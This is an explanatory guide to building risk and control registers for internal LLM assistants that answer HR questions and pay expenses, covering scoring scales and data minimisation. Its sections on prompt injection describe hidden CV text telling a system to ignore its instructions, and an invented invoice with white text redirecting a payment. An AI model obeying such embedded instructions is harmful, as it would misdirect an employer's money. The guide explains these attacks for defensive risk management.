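# Risk and control registers for internal LLM assistants: data minimisation, decision rights and excessive agency

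## What an internal assistant is and what a register records

An internal assistant is a chatbot for an organisation's own staff, with access to the organisation's documents or systems. It runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text from all the text before it. Staff ask it how much leave they have left, or whether a taxi fare counts as an expense. In some organisations it also acts for them, by booking leave or paying expense claims.

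A risk register is a list of what could go wrong, who is responsible for each risk and what the organisation is doing about it. It may be just a spreadsheet.

In an invented example, an employer of 2,000 people has an assistant that gives 20,000 answers a month, about ten per employee. It also makes 50,000 tool calls a month, which are requests from the model that other software carries out. Two of its four tools only read data. One searches the HR and expenses policies, and the other looks up an employee's leave balance. The third tool files leave requests, which changes an HR record, and the fourth pays expense claims, which moves money out of a bank account.

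### From a question to an answer or an action

Suppose an employee asks whether her employer will refund a taxi home after a late client meeting. The application, the ordinary software around the model, always sends her question to the model in a prompt that also contains the employer's standing instructions, the earlier part of the conversation and a list of available tools. As Aalto University's *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation* sets out, each tool is listed with a name, a description and a schema of the details a request must contain.

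The expenses policy is not in the prompt yet, so the model first outputs a tool call, a short structured text that contains the name of the policy search tool and the search terms. The application runs the search, adds the matching passages to the prompt and sends it back to the model. Fetching passages in this way is called retrieval, and some assistants do it before the model first runs. The model then uses the passages to write an answer, such as "Yes, after nine in the evening and with a receipt."

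Now she asks the assistant to pay the claim she filed last week. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes five steps in this exchange. The application sends the model a request with the available tools; the model returns a tool call; code on the application's side executes it; the application sends the result back; and the model writes its reply. In the guide's words, the code can "take actions suggested by the model". Here, the model only produces text containing a claim number and a payee, and a payment program acts on that text to move the money.

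Errors can therefore arise in either the model or the application. The model may call the wrong tool, or call the right tool with the wrong person's details. Because users can type anything, Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* also leaves the model to determine when a call is needed. The application may then run a bad request unchecked. In Aalto University's version of the loop, the application inspects and validates each request before running anything. If an employer skips this step and the application runs every well-formed request, the model in effect has the finance department's payment rights.

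The last part is the log, which records what happened. Without it, nobody can tell whether a wrong payment began with the employee's wording, an out-of-date policy page or the model. For uses with significant impact, COSO, a body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives, recommends keeping prompts, outputs, system messages, the model version, its settings and the plugins in use (*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, 2026). Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* adds approvals, which matter for an assistant that makes payments.

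### How it differs from ordinary software

A fault in a payroll program tends to produce the same error every month, so a tester can reproduce it, fix it and confirm that it has gone. A language model can give two different answers to the same question, and one of them may be wrong, so a single passed test proves little. COSO calls generative AI "probabilistic, not deterministic" and concludes that staff should treat its outputs as claims to check. If 99 per cent of the invented assistant's answers are right, 200 a month are still wrong, and the employer has to decide whether that number is acceptable. COSO expects organisations to move from pass-or-fail tests towards tolerance ranges for accuracy, data leakage and other qualities.

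The errors are also hard to see. When ordinary software fails, it often crashes or prints something absurd, and people notice. An assistant's wrong answer about parental leave can be as clear and courteous as a right one, so relying on staff to spot mistakes is a weak control.

When an employer rents its model from an outside company, the model may change without the employer doing anything. COSO warns that buying in a system limits what the customer can see of its training data, model updates and update frequency. In one of its teaching cases, a legal team used generative AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The AI supplier updated the text-recognition component, which made the results worse. A quarterly check caught the decline, and the team went back to the old version within 24 hours. COSO rightly presents this as a success, but a quarterly check could leave such a fault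 running for most of three months, and going back is possible only while the old version is still available. COSO's cases are anonymous and give no failure rates, so they show how a fault can spread through an organisation but not how often this happens.

Only the model behaves this way. The payment program and the HR database are ordinary software, and a rule in the payment program holds whatever the model outputs. COSO also asks whether a job needs generative AI at all, since fixed rules are sometimes more reliable and less risky. For example, a "pay" button on the claims page would do much of what the payment tool does.

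### How it differs from a public chatbot

An internal assistant's users are employees who have signed in, whereas a chatbot on a shop's website mostly answers strangers from pages that anyone can read. The employer therefore knows who is asking, can limit what each person sees, and can discipline someone who abuses the tool. But trust also creates risks. People believe and act on what their employer's own system tells them about their pay and leave, and an employee who is curious about a colleague's records already has access to the assistant.

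The data behind the assistant are confidential, and the search that supplies them to the model can return too much. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that a user may retrieve documents they have no right to see even where the model itself is safe. Confidential material can also leak outwards. In another of COSO's cases, an assistant that drafted emails to customers sometimes included unpublished product plans, even though nobody had attacked it.

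Access to internal systems makes the largest difference, because bad text can then lead to bad actions. It also makes prompt injection more dangerous. In this attack, to which both public and internal chatbots are vulnerable, text in the model's input makes it depart from its operator's or user's instructions. A user can type the hostile text into the chat (direct injection), or an attacker can hide it in something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a document (indirect injection).

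*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter whose system scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text to his CV that tells the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the system does. Databases once suffered from a similar attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker typed commands into a box meant for data. Programmers solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database could not treat data as a command. David C explains that a language model has no such separation to enforce, because it receives instructions and documents as one run of text and predicts what comes next.

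An employee of the invented employer might paste the text of a hotel invoice into the chat and ask whether the policy covers it. The invoice contains an instruction to pay the refund to a different bank account, written in white letters on a white background so that the employee, who is honest, hasn't seen it. If the payment tool accepts an account number from the model, whoever wrote the instruction could take the employer's money. A chatbot without tools would, at worst, give an odd reply.

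Developers can make injection harder, for example by marking which parts of a prompt are data or by training models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data. David C thinks such measures make the attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out, and he advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" it. He judges the possible damage by assuming the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

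That argument from mechanism is a good one, but it does not show how often attacks succeed. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes rankings of software weaknesses, again put prompt injection first in its 2026 list for language-model applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the next two places went to the disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task requires. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports few recorded incidents of prompt injection. Attacks may be rare, or victims may fail to notice them or choose not to disclose them. An employer cannot infer the frequency of attacks from the ranking, but it can work out what its own payment tool would allow.

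### One row of the register

The US standards institute NIST publishes a template for cybersecurity risk registers that needs few changes to suit an internal assistant. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good outcomes as well as bad ones. For the assistant, a risk can be defined more narrowly as something that may happen and would do harm.

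A row in the register needs a cause and a consequence as well as an event. In one example, construction work cuts a fibre-optic cable that had no protective conduit, the data centre loses its connection, and the finance systems go down. The digging is the cause and the loss of the finance systems is the consequence. The missing conduit is also part of the cause, and it is more useful to record because the organisation has more control over conduits than over other people's construction work.

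The owner is the person accountable for the risk. COSO wants owners to have the authority to make changes as well as the responsibility when things go wrong. The sample register from Quinn and colleagues lists individuals by name and, for ransomware, a backup owner as well. If the column names a department instead, everyone in it can assume that a colleague is handling the risk.

Inherent risk is the risk before the organisation applies any controls, and residual risk is what remains after them. Inherent risk usually has to be imagined, because hardly any system runs without controls. Quinn and colleagues mostly work with "current" risk, the risk given the controls already in place. According to their template, this figure is called "inherent" in later reviews. Two departments can easily use "inherent" in different senses, so a register should state which sense applies.

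Preventive controls stop a harmful event, detective controls reveal it during or afterwards, and corrective controls limit or reverse the harm once somebody has found it. Quinn and colleagues also list compensating controls, which make up for a weakness in another control, and deterrents such as the threat of prosecution, which may discourage a dishonest employee but have no effect on a model's mistakes.

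Here is a full row for a payment to the wrong person. The entries are illustrative, and the scores stay blank until the employer chooses a scale.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | PAY-01 |
| Priority | |
| Category | Payments |
| Event | The payment tool pays an approved expense claim to the wrong employee. |
| Cause | The model puts the wrong employee number in the tool call, for instance because two employees share a name. The payment program does not compare the number with the claim. |
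| Consequence | The employer has to recover the money or lose it. The rightful claimant waits. The recipient may learn about a colleague's expenses. |
| Owner | Head of finance operations, by name; the payroll manager as backup |
| Inherent likelihood, impact and score | |
| Response | Mitigate |
| Preventive control | The payment program takes the payee and bank account from the approved claim and ignores any in the tool call. |
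| Detective control | Finance compares the assistant's payments with approved claims every working day. |
| Corrective control | Finance suspends the payment tool, recalls or reclaims the money, and pays the right person. |
| Cost of the response | Eight days of a developer's time, then half an hour a day in finance |
| Residual likelihood, impact and score | |
| Status | Open. The daily comparison is running; the change to the payment program is in development. |

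"Mitigate" is one of four responses in the NIST scheme. The employer could also accept the risk, transfer part of it to an insurer, or avoid it by removing the payment tool and sending staff back to the claims page.

The preventive control does not change the model, which may still confuse the two employees who share a name. But the wrong number no longer has any effect, and the hidden line in the hotel invoice fails for the same reason. If the model gives the wrong claim number, however, the program will pay the owner of that claim. It will also still pay a claim that was false to begin with. These two events need different remedies, so each needs its own row in the register.

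The detective and corrective controls depend on each other. A bank may be able to recall a payment on the day it leaves, but a month later the employer has to ask a colleague to return money he may have spent. A daily comparison is therefore more useful than a monthly one, even if both would eventually find the same errors.

This row has more fields than NIST's template, which describes the whole scenario in one field and all the controls in another. Quinn and colleagues leave the number of fields to each organisation and ask only for consistent use. They also suggest a separate detail record for assumptions, dates and the people involved in each decision, so that the register stays short enough to read.

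## Finding, writing and scoring the risks

The risk in PAY-01 is easy to think of because most people have received an email meant for a colleague with a similar name. Less obvious risks need a more deliberate search. COSO starts from what a system does, and OWASP from what commonly goes wrong in language-model applications. GovTech, the Singaporean government's technology agency, offers a set of parts that an organisation combines into risks.

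### Three ways to search

COSO sorts uses of generative AI into eight capability types, on the grounds that product names change too fast to be a useful basis. The types follow data through an organisation:

- extracting data from sources such as emails
- cleaning and combining it
- processing transactions
- running workflows of several steps
- producing forecasts and judgements
- monitoring for anomalies
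- retrieving and summarising knowledge
- working with people through a chat interface

The invented assistant covers at least three of these. Its policy search is knowledge retrieval, its expense payments are transaction processing, and staff use both through a chat window.

COSO wants each use to have a written objective before anyone looks for risks. The employer then considers how bias, prompt injection, dependence on a supplier or hallucination (plausible but false output) could defeat that objective. "What if" questions help, such as "What if HR publishes a new expenses policy and the search index still contains the old one?" COSO recommends keeping the questions on file, since auditors can use them later. People who run finance or HR processes can do this without knowing much about language models. But the types are broad. A wrong payee, a double payment and a fraud all fall under transaction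 processing, even though they need different controls.

OWASP's list is quicker to use. SC Media reports that the 2026 edition ranks supply-chain weaknesses fourth, followed by data or model poisoning, unbounded consumption of computing resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden instructions, flaws in the search technology behind retrieval, and unsafe handling of model output. Some of these would not occur to a finance department. Unbounded consumption, for instance, includes an assistant that gets stuck in a loop and runs up a large computing bill. But the ranking covers language-model applications in general. It places poisoning above misinformation, although an employer that rents its model and uses it to answer 20,000 policy questions a month probably has more to fear from wrong answers.

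The Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, present, builds each risk from an element, a failure mode and a hazard. The elements are of three kinds:

- Components: the model, its tools, its instructions and its memory, which includes any knowledge base.
- Design: how several agents fit together, who may access what, and how the organisation monitors the system.
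- Capabilities: thirteen kinds of action, such as planning, conversation, business transactions and running code.

There are three failure modes: the agent itself can fail, an attacker can manipulate it, or a tool or resource can malfunction. The hazard is the resulting harm. The framework has nine categories of hazard, including data breaches, discriminatory content and misrepresentation.

Khoo and colleagues analyse capabilities rather than individual tools because many tools do the same job, and a single code repository connector can both read and change code. They also expect people without technical training to find actions easier to think about than software.

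Twenty elements, three failure modes and nine hazards give 540 combinations, most of which make no sense. A set of instructions, for example, cannot have a tool malfunction. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support, and their draft register has 46. This rule keeps out far-fetched risks, but it could also exclude a fault specific to one employer, such as a payment program that fails to compare an employee number with a claim. It is safer to apply the rule to general risks and let staff add local ones from experience.

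For the invented employer, this framework is probably the most productive of the three because it requires someone to consider every failure mode for every tool. OWASP's list is then useful for catching attacks that HR staff don't know about.

### Four more risks for the register

Khoo and colleagues define business transactions as exchanges of money, services or commitments with external parties. Expense payments go to employees, but the money still leaves the bank account, so they can be treated as business transactions too. PAY-01, in which the model supplies the wrong employee number, is an agent failure. The hotel invoice with a bank account number hidden in it is an example of external manipulation. A tool malfunction could also cause a risk that is not yet on the list. If the payment program pays a claim but its confirmation arrives late, the application reports an error to the model.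 The model then reasonably sends the request again, and the employee is paid twice.

Memory and access controls yield two more risks. All four entries are illustrative.

| Identifier | Element | Failure mode | Hazard | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAY-02 | Business transactions | External manipulation | Illegal activities (fraud) | Because the payment tool accepts an account number from the model, text hidden in an invoice could send an expense payment to a stranger, and the employer loses the money. |
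| PAY-03 | Business transactions | Tool malfunction | Application | Because the payment program does not reject repeated requests, a late confirmation could cause a double payment, and the employer has to recover the second one. |
| POL-01 | Memory | Resource malfunction | Misrepresentation | Because the search index still contains last year's policy, the assistant could promise a refund that the employer no longer gives, and the employee is out of pocket. |
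| BAL-01 | Roles and access controls | Tool malfunction | Identity and access management | Because the leave tool looks up any employee number it receives, an employee could see a colleague's balance, and the employer has disclosed personal data. |

Each entry has a cause, an event and a consequence. "Hallucination" alone is not enough because it names a tendency of language models, not what happens to the employer. A practical test of the wording is whether somebody in finance could tell at the end of the year if the event had occurred.

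The double payment fits poorly under its hazard, "Application", which covers system failures and unintended uses of software. None of the nine categories is simply the loss of money through an honest mistake. Khoo and colleagues describe the categories as an aid to finding risks, not a rigid taxonomy, so the employer can add a tenth.

Going through the elements one at a time can also miss risks that arise from combining two of them. If any employee can edit a policy page, the policy search alone could produce a wrong answer, but it could not move money. The payment tool acts only when a signed-in employee asks for something. With both in place, someone could plant an instruction on the page, the model would read it when a colleague asked about taxis, and the payment tool might carry it out.

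Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* that such interactions make failures hard to predict and trace, and that organisations need to look for them by attacking a working system in a sandbox. They did this with a research assistant made by NVIDIA, where most of them work, and released records of 10,796 runs, some with defences and some without. The invented employer can't do this on paper, but it can check each of the six pairs among its four tools to see whether the output of one could trigger the other.

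### From 38 risks to 17 controls

A long list of risks is of little use until someone decides which ones matter. Khoo and colleagues demonstrate this step on a hypothetical agent that takes a research question, plans the work, searches the web and writes a report. They identify 38 risks that apply to the agent because of its components, its design, and its capabilities for planning, conversation and internet search.

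Each risk is scored from 1 to 5 for impact and from 1 to 5 for likelihood. In this hypothetical case, the agent's owner acts only on risks that score at least 3 for impact and at least 4 for likelihood. Ten risks meet both thresholds, and the draft register links them to 17 controls. Prompt injection through malicious websites scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, because real attacks of this kind have succeeded without any access to the system.

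The method is attractive because seventeen controls are a manageable amount of work. But nobody built the agent, so we can't know whether those ten risks would have caused the most trouble, whether the other 28 were harmless, or whether the controls would have worked. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has had no empirical evaluation yet.

The result is also hard to reproduce. The appendix of individual scores has 28 rows instead of 38, and it marks nine risks as relevant instead of ten. Only three of those nine are also in the list of ten. Two of the ten are numbered 53 and 54, although the register stops at 46, and two others fall below the threshold in the appendix. A second hypothetical agent, which writes web applications, has 48 applicable risks, two more than the register contains. Perhaps some of the figures come from an earlier, longer draft. These slips don't undermine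 the way the framework builds risks, but "38, 10 and 17" only illustrates a procedure and should not serve as a benchmark for other assistants.

The appendix lists the risk that missing records make a failure impossible to audit twice and scores it inconsistently, with an impact of 1 in one row and 2 in the other. Neither row reaches the threshold, but if the same people can give one risk two different scores in one table, we should expect two departments of the same employer to differ too.

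A minimum on each scale also discards unlikely risks, however severe. It excludes a fraud with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 but keeps a nuisance with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4.

### The UK government's scales

Departments are more likely to agree on whether a risk scores 3 or 4 if each number has a fixed meaning. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (September 2026) has scales that define each score. It is for public bodies, but companies can use the scales too.

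| Score | Likelihood | Financial loss | Downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 | Under 1 hour |
| 2 | 5% to 20% | £10,000 to £50,000 | 1 to 4 hours |
| 3 | 20% to 50% | £50,000 to £200,000 | 4 to 8 hours |
| 4 | 50% to 80% | £200,000 to £1 million | 8 to 24 hours |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1 million | Over 24 hours |

The toolkit also has bands for effects such as staff turnover, complaints and press coverage. The risk score is likelihood multiplied by impact, so it runs from 1 to 25. If one event has several effects, a team can use the highest impact or a weighted combination.

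The figures used here to score PAY-01 are all illustrative. Suppose that 1,500 of the assistant's 50,000 monthly tool calls are payments, averaging £120 each, and that without controls one payment in 10,000 goes to the wrong employee. The employer makes 18,000 payments a year, so it should expect 1.8 errors. The probability of at least one is 1 − 0.9999^18,000, or about 83 per cent, which gives a likelihood score of 5.

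Over a single month the probability is about 14 per cent, and the likelihood score would be 2. The toolkit doesn't specify a period for its percentages, so a register needs one stated period for every row. A year is a sensible choice because it matches the budget period.

The expected loss is 1.8 × £120, or £216 a year, so the financial impact is 1 and the score is 5. But the recipient may also learn about a colleague's expenses. The toolkit's impact table has no band for privacy, and the closest entry is probably a "slight decrease" in morale, which has an impact of 2. If the employer uses the highest impact, PAY-01 has an inherent score of 5 × 2 = 10.

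Once the payment program takes the payee from the approved claim, the error rate might fall to one in a million. The probability over a year would then be about 1.8 per cent and the residual score 1 × 2 = 2. Until the developers finish that change, the score stays at 10. Finance compares payments with claims every day, but this control doesn't change the score because the financial impact was already in the lowest band.

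The pound bands need adjusting to the organisation. The toolkit rates a loss of £150,000 as "moderate", but it could close a small charity. The toolkit also lets a team weight scores, and suggests that an internal system may raise fewer financial concerns and more concerns about redress. That may be true of a policy search, but an internal assistant that pays expenses can still raise financial concerns.

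### Where a likelihood comes from

The error rate of one in 10,000 was invented, and a real employer would have to estimate its own. The toolkit acknowledges that AI projects lack historical data and recommends combining past records, model tests, expert judgement and trials with users.

It takes a great many tests to show that errors are very rare. If 1,500 test payments all reach the right person, the true error rate could still be one in 500, because a system with that rate would get through 1,500 payments without an error about 5 per cent of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, the employer would need about 30,000 payments without an error, which would take 20 months at 1,500 a month.

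OWASP based earlier editions of its list on practitioners' votes alone, but for 2026 it added public incident records. ReversingLabs, a software security company, describes the new method. The project leaders gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. They built classifiers to read the records and found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The votes count for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The leaders say they chose these weights because the list is meant to express a consensus, which one noisy year of data could override.

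The choice of weights can reverse the ranking of two risks. Suppose, with invented figures, that prompt injection scores 95 out of 100 in the vote and 10 in the incident data, while misinformation scores 40 and 90. With OWASP's weights, prompt injection gets about 74 points and misinformation 52.5, but with equal weights misinformation leads by 65 to 52.5. Prompt injection ranks higher only if the vote makes up more than about 59 per cent of the total weight.

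According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's report acknowledges that prompt injection would not be in the top ten if risks were ranked by raw incidents alone. OWASP explains that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk. This could well be right, but a high count would also have been evidence of a serious risk, so on this reasoning no count could be evidence against the ranking. A better test would compare organisations with strong and weak defences, or count the attacks that defences blocked. An employer can at least count blocked attacks in its own logs.

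Advait Patel, an engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that voters did not rank misinformation highly, although it appears often in the incident record. Infosecurity Magazine reports that opinion and incidents correspond closely for sensitive information disclosure. In an OWASP press release (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, a supporter of the project, says that opinion and incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency. The case for sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency is therefore firmer than the case for putting prompt injection first, which depends on expert judgement about a weakness in how the models work.

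Reporting bias also keeps failures of internal assistants out of public records. A vulnerability database mostly contains flaws that somebody found in a product and chose to publish. If the invented assistant gives a wrong answer about parental leave, HR corrects it and no outsider hears of it. Even a complete list of incidents would not give a probability without the number of applications in use and how much people used them. Public incidents are a good source of risks to consider, but the employer has to estimate likelihoods from its own tests and logs.

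### What the product hides

Even with good estimates, multiplying the scores can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose, for illustration, that an out-of-date mileage rate has an 85 per cent chance of costing the employer £55,000 over a year, and a fraud through the payment tool has a 45 per cent chance of costing it £900,000.

| Risk | Likelihood score | Impact score | Product | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
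| Mileage error | 5 | 3 | 15 | £46,750 |
| Payment fraud | 3 | 4 | 12 | £405,000 |

The mileage error comes first, although the fraud has an expected loss more than eight times as large.

The cause is the uneven width of the bands. A probability of 85 per cent is less than twice 45 per cent but is two bands higher, while a loss of £900,000 is about sixteen times £55,000 but is only one band higher. Each impact band starts at four or five times the start of the previous one, so the impact scores behave roughly like logarithms. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities, but multiplying them has no such meaning. Adding the scores would therefore be more logical, but it would not help here (8 against 7), because the upper likelihood bands are much closer together than the impact bands.

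Other values in the same bands can produce the same result. A risk with a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 4 has an expected loss between £40,000 (20 per cent of £200,000) and £500,000 (50 per cent of £1 million). With a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 3, the range is £40,000 to £200,000. The second combination has the higher score, but its minimum expected loss is the same and its maximum is much lower.

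The distortion is worst when frequent events are cheap and rare ones are expensive, which is normal for payments. For example, a supplier's update could make the model give the wrong employee number in every payment request. If nobody noticed for a month, £180,000 would go to the wrong people. With a 3 per cent chance of this in a year, the financial score is 1 × 3 = 3 and the expected loss is £5,400, before any recoveries. The occasional errors in PAY-01 score higher, at 5 on money alone, but cost £216, which is one twenty-fifth as much.

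How the employer divides its risks into rows also affects the scores. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of some serious payment error in a year, with an impact of 3. One row for all such errors scores 4 × 3 = 12. Three rows, for three independent and equally likely causes, would each have a likelihood of about 26 per cent and score 3 × 3 = 9. If the employer reviews only scores of 10 or more, it would no longer review payment errors, although the overall risk is the same. The causes still need separate rows because they need different controls, but the register should also have a total for payment errors.

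The scale is still useful because it is quick, people without statistical training can use it, and it can include harms that have no sensible price, such as a discriminatory answer about parental leave. If the score is only used to choose what a meeting discusses first, a wrong ranking wastes a few minutes, but it matters much more when the score determines which risks get a control.

Giving an expected loss as a range is no more falsely precise than scoring the risk in bands, because both rest on the same guessed probabilities. A team that scores a risk at 3 and 4 has already claimed that its expected loss lies between £40,000 and £500,000, and it needs no new information to write that range in the register.

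The size of a single loss matters as well as the expected loss. An employer with £2 million in reserves should worry more about one loss of £900,000 than about twenty of £45,000. This is another reason to doubt the product score, which ranked the fraud below the mileage error.

The employer can keep the toolkit's bands and avoid most of these faults. It should record the estimated probability and loss beside the scores, sort the financial risks by expected loss, and review every risk with an impact of 5, whatever its likelihood. It should use a separate ranking for harms it cannot express in money.

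### How much risk to accept

Once the risks are sorted, how many of them the employer should treat depends on its risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk it is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. The UK toolkit calls setting this appetite the hardest part of the exercise. It describes five levels of appetite (averse, minimal, cautious, open and eager) for nine categories of risk and recommends that a department's board approve the choice.

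An organisation that is "averse" to legal risk has no appetite for any AI project that might face a legal challenge, even if the challenge would be hopeless. Hardly any HR assistant could meet that standard. At the "cautious" level, a project may go ahead if a challenge would have little chance of success.

The toolkit warns that projects will have difficulty without measurable levels, but its own sample wording uses phrases such as "little chance". The samples are meant to be adapted, so the invented employer could define "cautious" in figures. For example, it might accept an expected loss of up to £5,000 a year from any one payment risk, but no single event costing more than £50,000.

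The occasional errors in PAY-01, at £216 a year, are well within these illustrative limits. The faulty update exceeds both, with an expected loss of £5,400 and a single loss of £180,000. If finance's daily comparison finds the fault after one working day, about 70 payments, worth roughly £8,600, will have been misdirected, and the expected loss falls to about £260. The comparison therefore brings the faulty update within the limits, although it made no difference to the score of PAY-01.

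BAL-01 needs a different kind of limit, because a colleague's leave balance has no obvious price. The employer might decide that the chance of one employee seeing another's record must stay below 5 per cent a year, whatever the financial loss.

Khoo and colleagues observe that some enterprises may set a high threshold to keep the number of relevant risks small. This makes the organisation's stated risk appetite depend on its staffing, though the temptation is understandable when three people have to deal with 38 risks. If the employer can't treat a risk above its limit, it should either remove the tool that creates it or record the risk as accepted, with the name of the person who accepted it.

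## Limiting the data an assistant can see, keep and reveal

The harm in BAL-01, where an employee sees a colleague's leave balance, depends on what else the leave tool returns. The balance alone is mildly embarrassing at worst, but a tool that returns the whole personnel record also reveals the colleague's salary, home address and reasons for sick leave.

Under Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, such data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. This principle is called data minimisation, and UK law has the same wording. Processing includes almost anything an organisation can do with data, so copying someone's salary into a prompt counts even if no human reads it. In *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations*, Barberá (2025) notes that the GDPR's preamble adds a further test,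 that an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose in another way. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, commissioned her report but does not necessarily share its views.

Minimisation covers how much data the assistant handles, confidentiality covers who sees it, purpose limitation covers what the employer uses it for, and storage limitation covers how long the employer keeps it. An assistant that reads an employee's entire file to tell her how much leave she has left does not breach confidentiality if only she sees the answer, but it has processed her salary and sickness record unnecessarily. Restricting the tool to the leave balance solves that problem. The employer could still breach purpose limitation by searching her questions for signs that she plans to resign, or storage limitation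 by keeping them for ten years.

The word "adequate" sets a lower limit on how much data the assistant should use. An employee's leave balance is very little data, but she can't use it to plan a holiday if it leaves out the week she booked yesterday.

### Where personal data collect

Suppose an employee types, "I'm having an operation in March. How much leave do I have left, and should I use it or take sick leave?" Personal data can then end up in the prompt, the retrieved passages, the tool results, the assistant's memory and the logs.

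When an employee mentions "an operation in March" in her question, she puts health data into the prompt before the assistant has done anything. Barberá recommends limiting what users can enter to what is essential and warning them not to share sensitive information. The application can also redact a prompt, for example by replacing a bank account number with a placeholder before the text goes to the model's supplier. Redaction software is good at finding data with a fixed format, but the mention of the operation has no fixed format, and the assistant couldn't answer the question properly without it.

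The main control on retrieved passages is a permission check before the search. When the system indexes a document, it splits the text into passages and stores with each one a list of the groups that may read it. When an employee asks a question, the application takes her identity from her sign-in, never from the model, and searches only the passages her groups may read. Checking permissions after the search works less well, because if she may not read nine of the ten best matches, the model has only one left to answer from. Checking the finished answer is worse still, because the model has already received the restricted text and may paraphrase it in a way the check misses.

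The index holds a copy of the permissions, which goes out of date when the permissions change. If somebody leaves the HR team at noon and the index updates at midnight, they can search HR's files for another twelve hours. The application can close this gap by checking the few selected passages against the live permissions before adding them to the prompt.

Leaving documents out of the index is often simpler. Barberá recommends restricting retrieval to approved sources that have been screened for privacy. The invented assistant's policy search needs only the published HR and expenses policies, which contain no personal data. An old email about a colleague's sick leave would match this employee's question quite well, but the search cannot find it if the mailbox is not indexed.

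Tool results stay in the model's input after the request that needed them. Each new prompt includes the earlier conversation, so a record that the leave tool returns at the start is still there when the employee later asks for help with an email to her manager.

Some assistants also have a memory, which carries facts from one conversation to the next. A note that this employee had an operation could affect answers she gets a year later. The invented assistant hardly needs a memory, because the HR system already holds current balances and the policy pages hold current rules. If the employer wants one anyway, it can limit it to a short list of items, such as a preferred language, give each a deletion date, and let employees see and remove stored items.

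Logs can contain a copy of all of this. They need the most thought, because auditors want them to be complete.

### One number or the whole record

HR systems commonly have a single function that other programs can call to get an employee's record, and a developer in a hurry will connect the assistant to it. The table compares that design with a narrower one, using illustrative figures that assume 4,000 leave lookups a month.

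| | Whole record | Single number |
|---|---|---|
| What the model supplies | An employee number | Nothing; the application uses the signed-in employee's number |
| What the model receives | 60 fields, including salary, address, bank details and sickness absences | 11.5 days |
| If the model picks the wrong person | The employee can see a colleague's record | The model cannot pick a person |
| Values sent to the model each month | 240,000 | 4,000 |

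The code between the HR system and the model can discard 59 of the 60 fields, so the narrower tool does not require a new HR system.

A tool that returns one number can't answer every question about leave. "Can I take two weeks in August?" depends on leave already booked and on how many days the employee may carry over. The employer can add those two values when it finds that people need them, though this takes some development time and means a few weeks of unhelpful answers. Developers can reasonably argue for returning the whole record because nobody can predict what staff will ask, but every lookup would then expose data that only a few questions might ever require. Managers who ask about their own team need a separate tool that checks the reporting line in the HR system before returning a balance.

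Barberá's method scores the two designs very differently. It rates probability and severity on four levels each. Probability is the average of seven criteria, such as how often people use the system and whether similar systems have failed before. Severity has eleven criteria, but seven of them can override the average, and the highest score among those seven becomes the severity score. One of the seven is the sensitivity of the data, and health data get the maximum of 4. In the matrix that combines the two scores, a severity of 4 always produces a "very high" risk, even with no evidence that such an event has ever happened.

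The personnel record contains reasons for sick leave, so a tool that returns all of it is a very high risk however good the security around it. The single number would probably score 2 for sensitivity. If none of the other overriding criteria scores higher and the probability is low, the risk is medium. That risk is hard to reduce further by making a leak less probable, because an assistant in daily use scores 4 for frequency. A risk needs an average of about 1.5 or less to count as "unlikely", so the other six criteria would all have to score 1.

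Barberá applies the method to a chatbot that helps a kitchen equipment company's customers and draws on their records. Using fictitious scores, Barberá rates eight risks, including a data breach, unlimited storage and a breach of data minimisation. Each has a low probability and a significant severity, which makes it a high risk. After mitigation, all eight fall to medium, which Barberá describes as "not yet acceptable". The company then has to strengthen its controls further or document why it will tolerate the remaining risk.

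The worked case is useful because it doesn't end with a clean pass, but the company can't use identical ratings to decide what to do first. Every risk scores 3 on the nature of the right at stake, and because that criterion overrides the others, no risk could be rated lower. An employer that uses the method should look at the scores for individual criteria as well as the final rating.

The kitchen company also dismisses avoiding the risks as impractical. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) leave more room for avoidance. They explain how Convention 108+, the updated version of an international treaty on personal data, applies to systems built on language models, and set out four steps: identify, assess, mitigate and monitor. Under the draft, carrying out an assessment does not by itself make processing legitimate. The assessment may show that mitigation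 would not be enough and that the organisation should redesign the processing or not start it. This applies directly to the leave tool, because the employer does not need to estimate how well its filters protect sickness records if the assistant never receives any.

### If the assistant respects permissions

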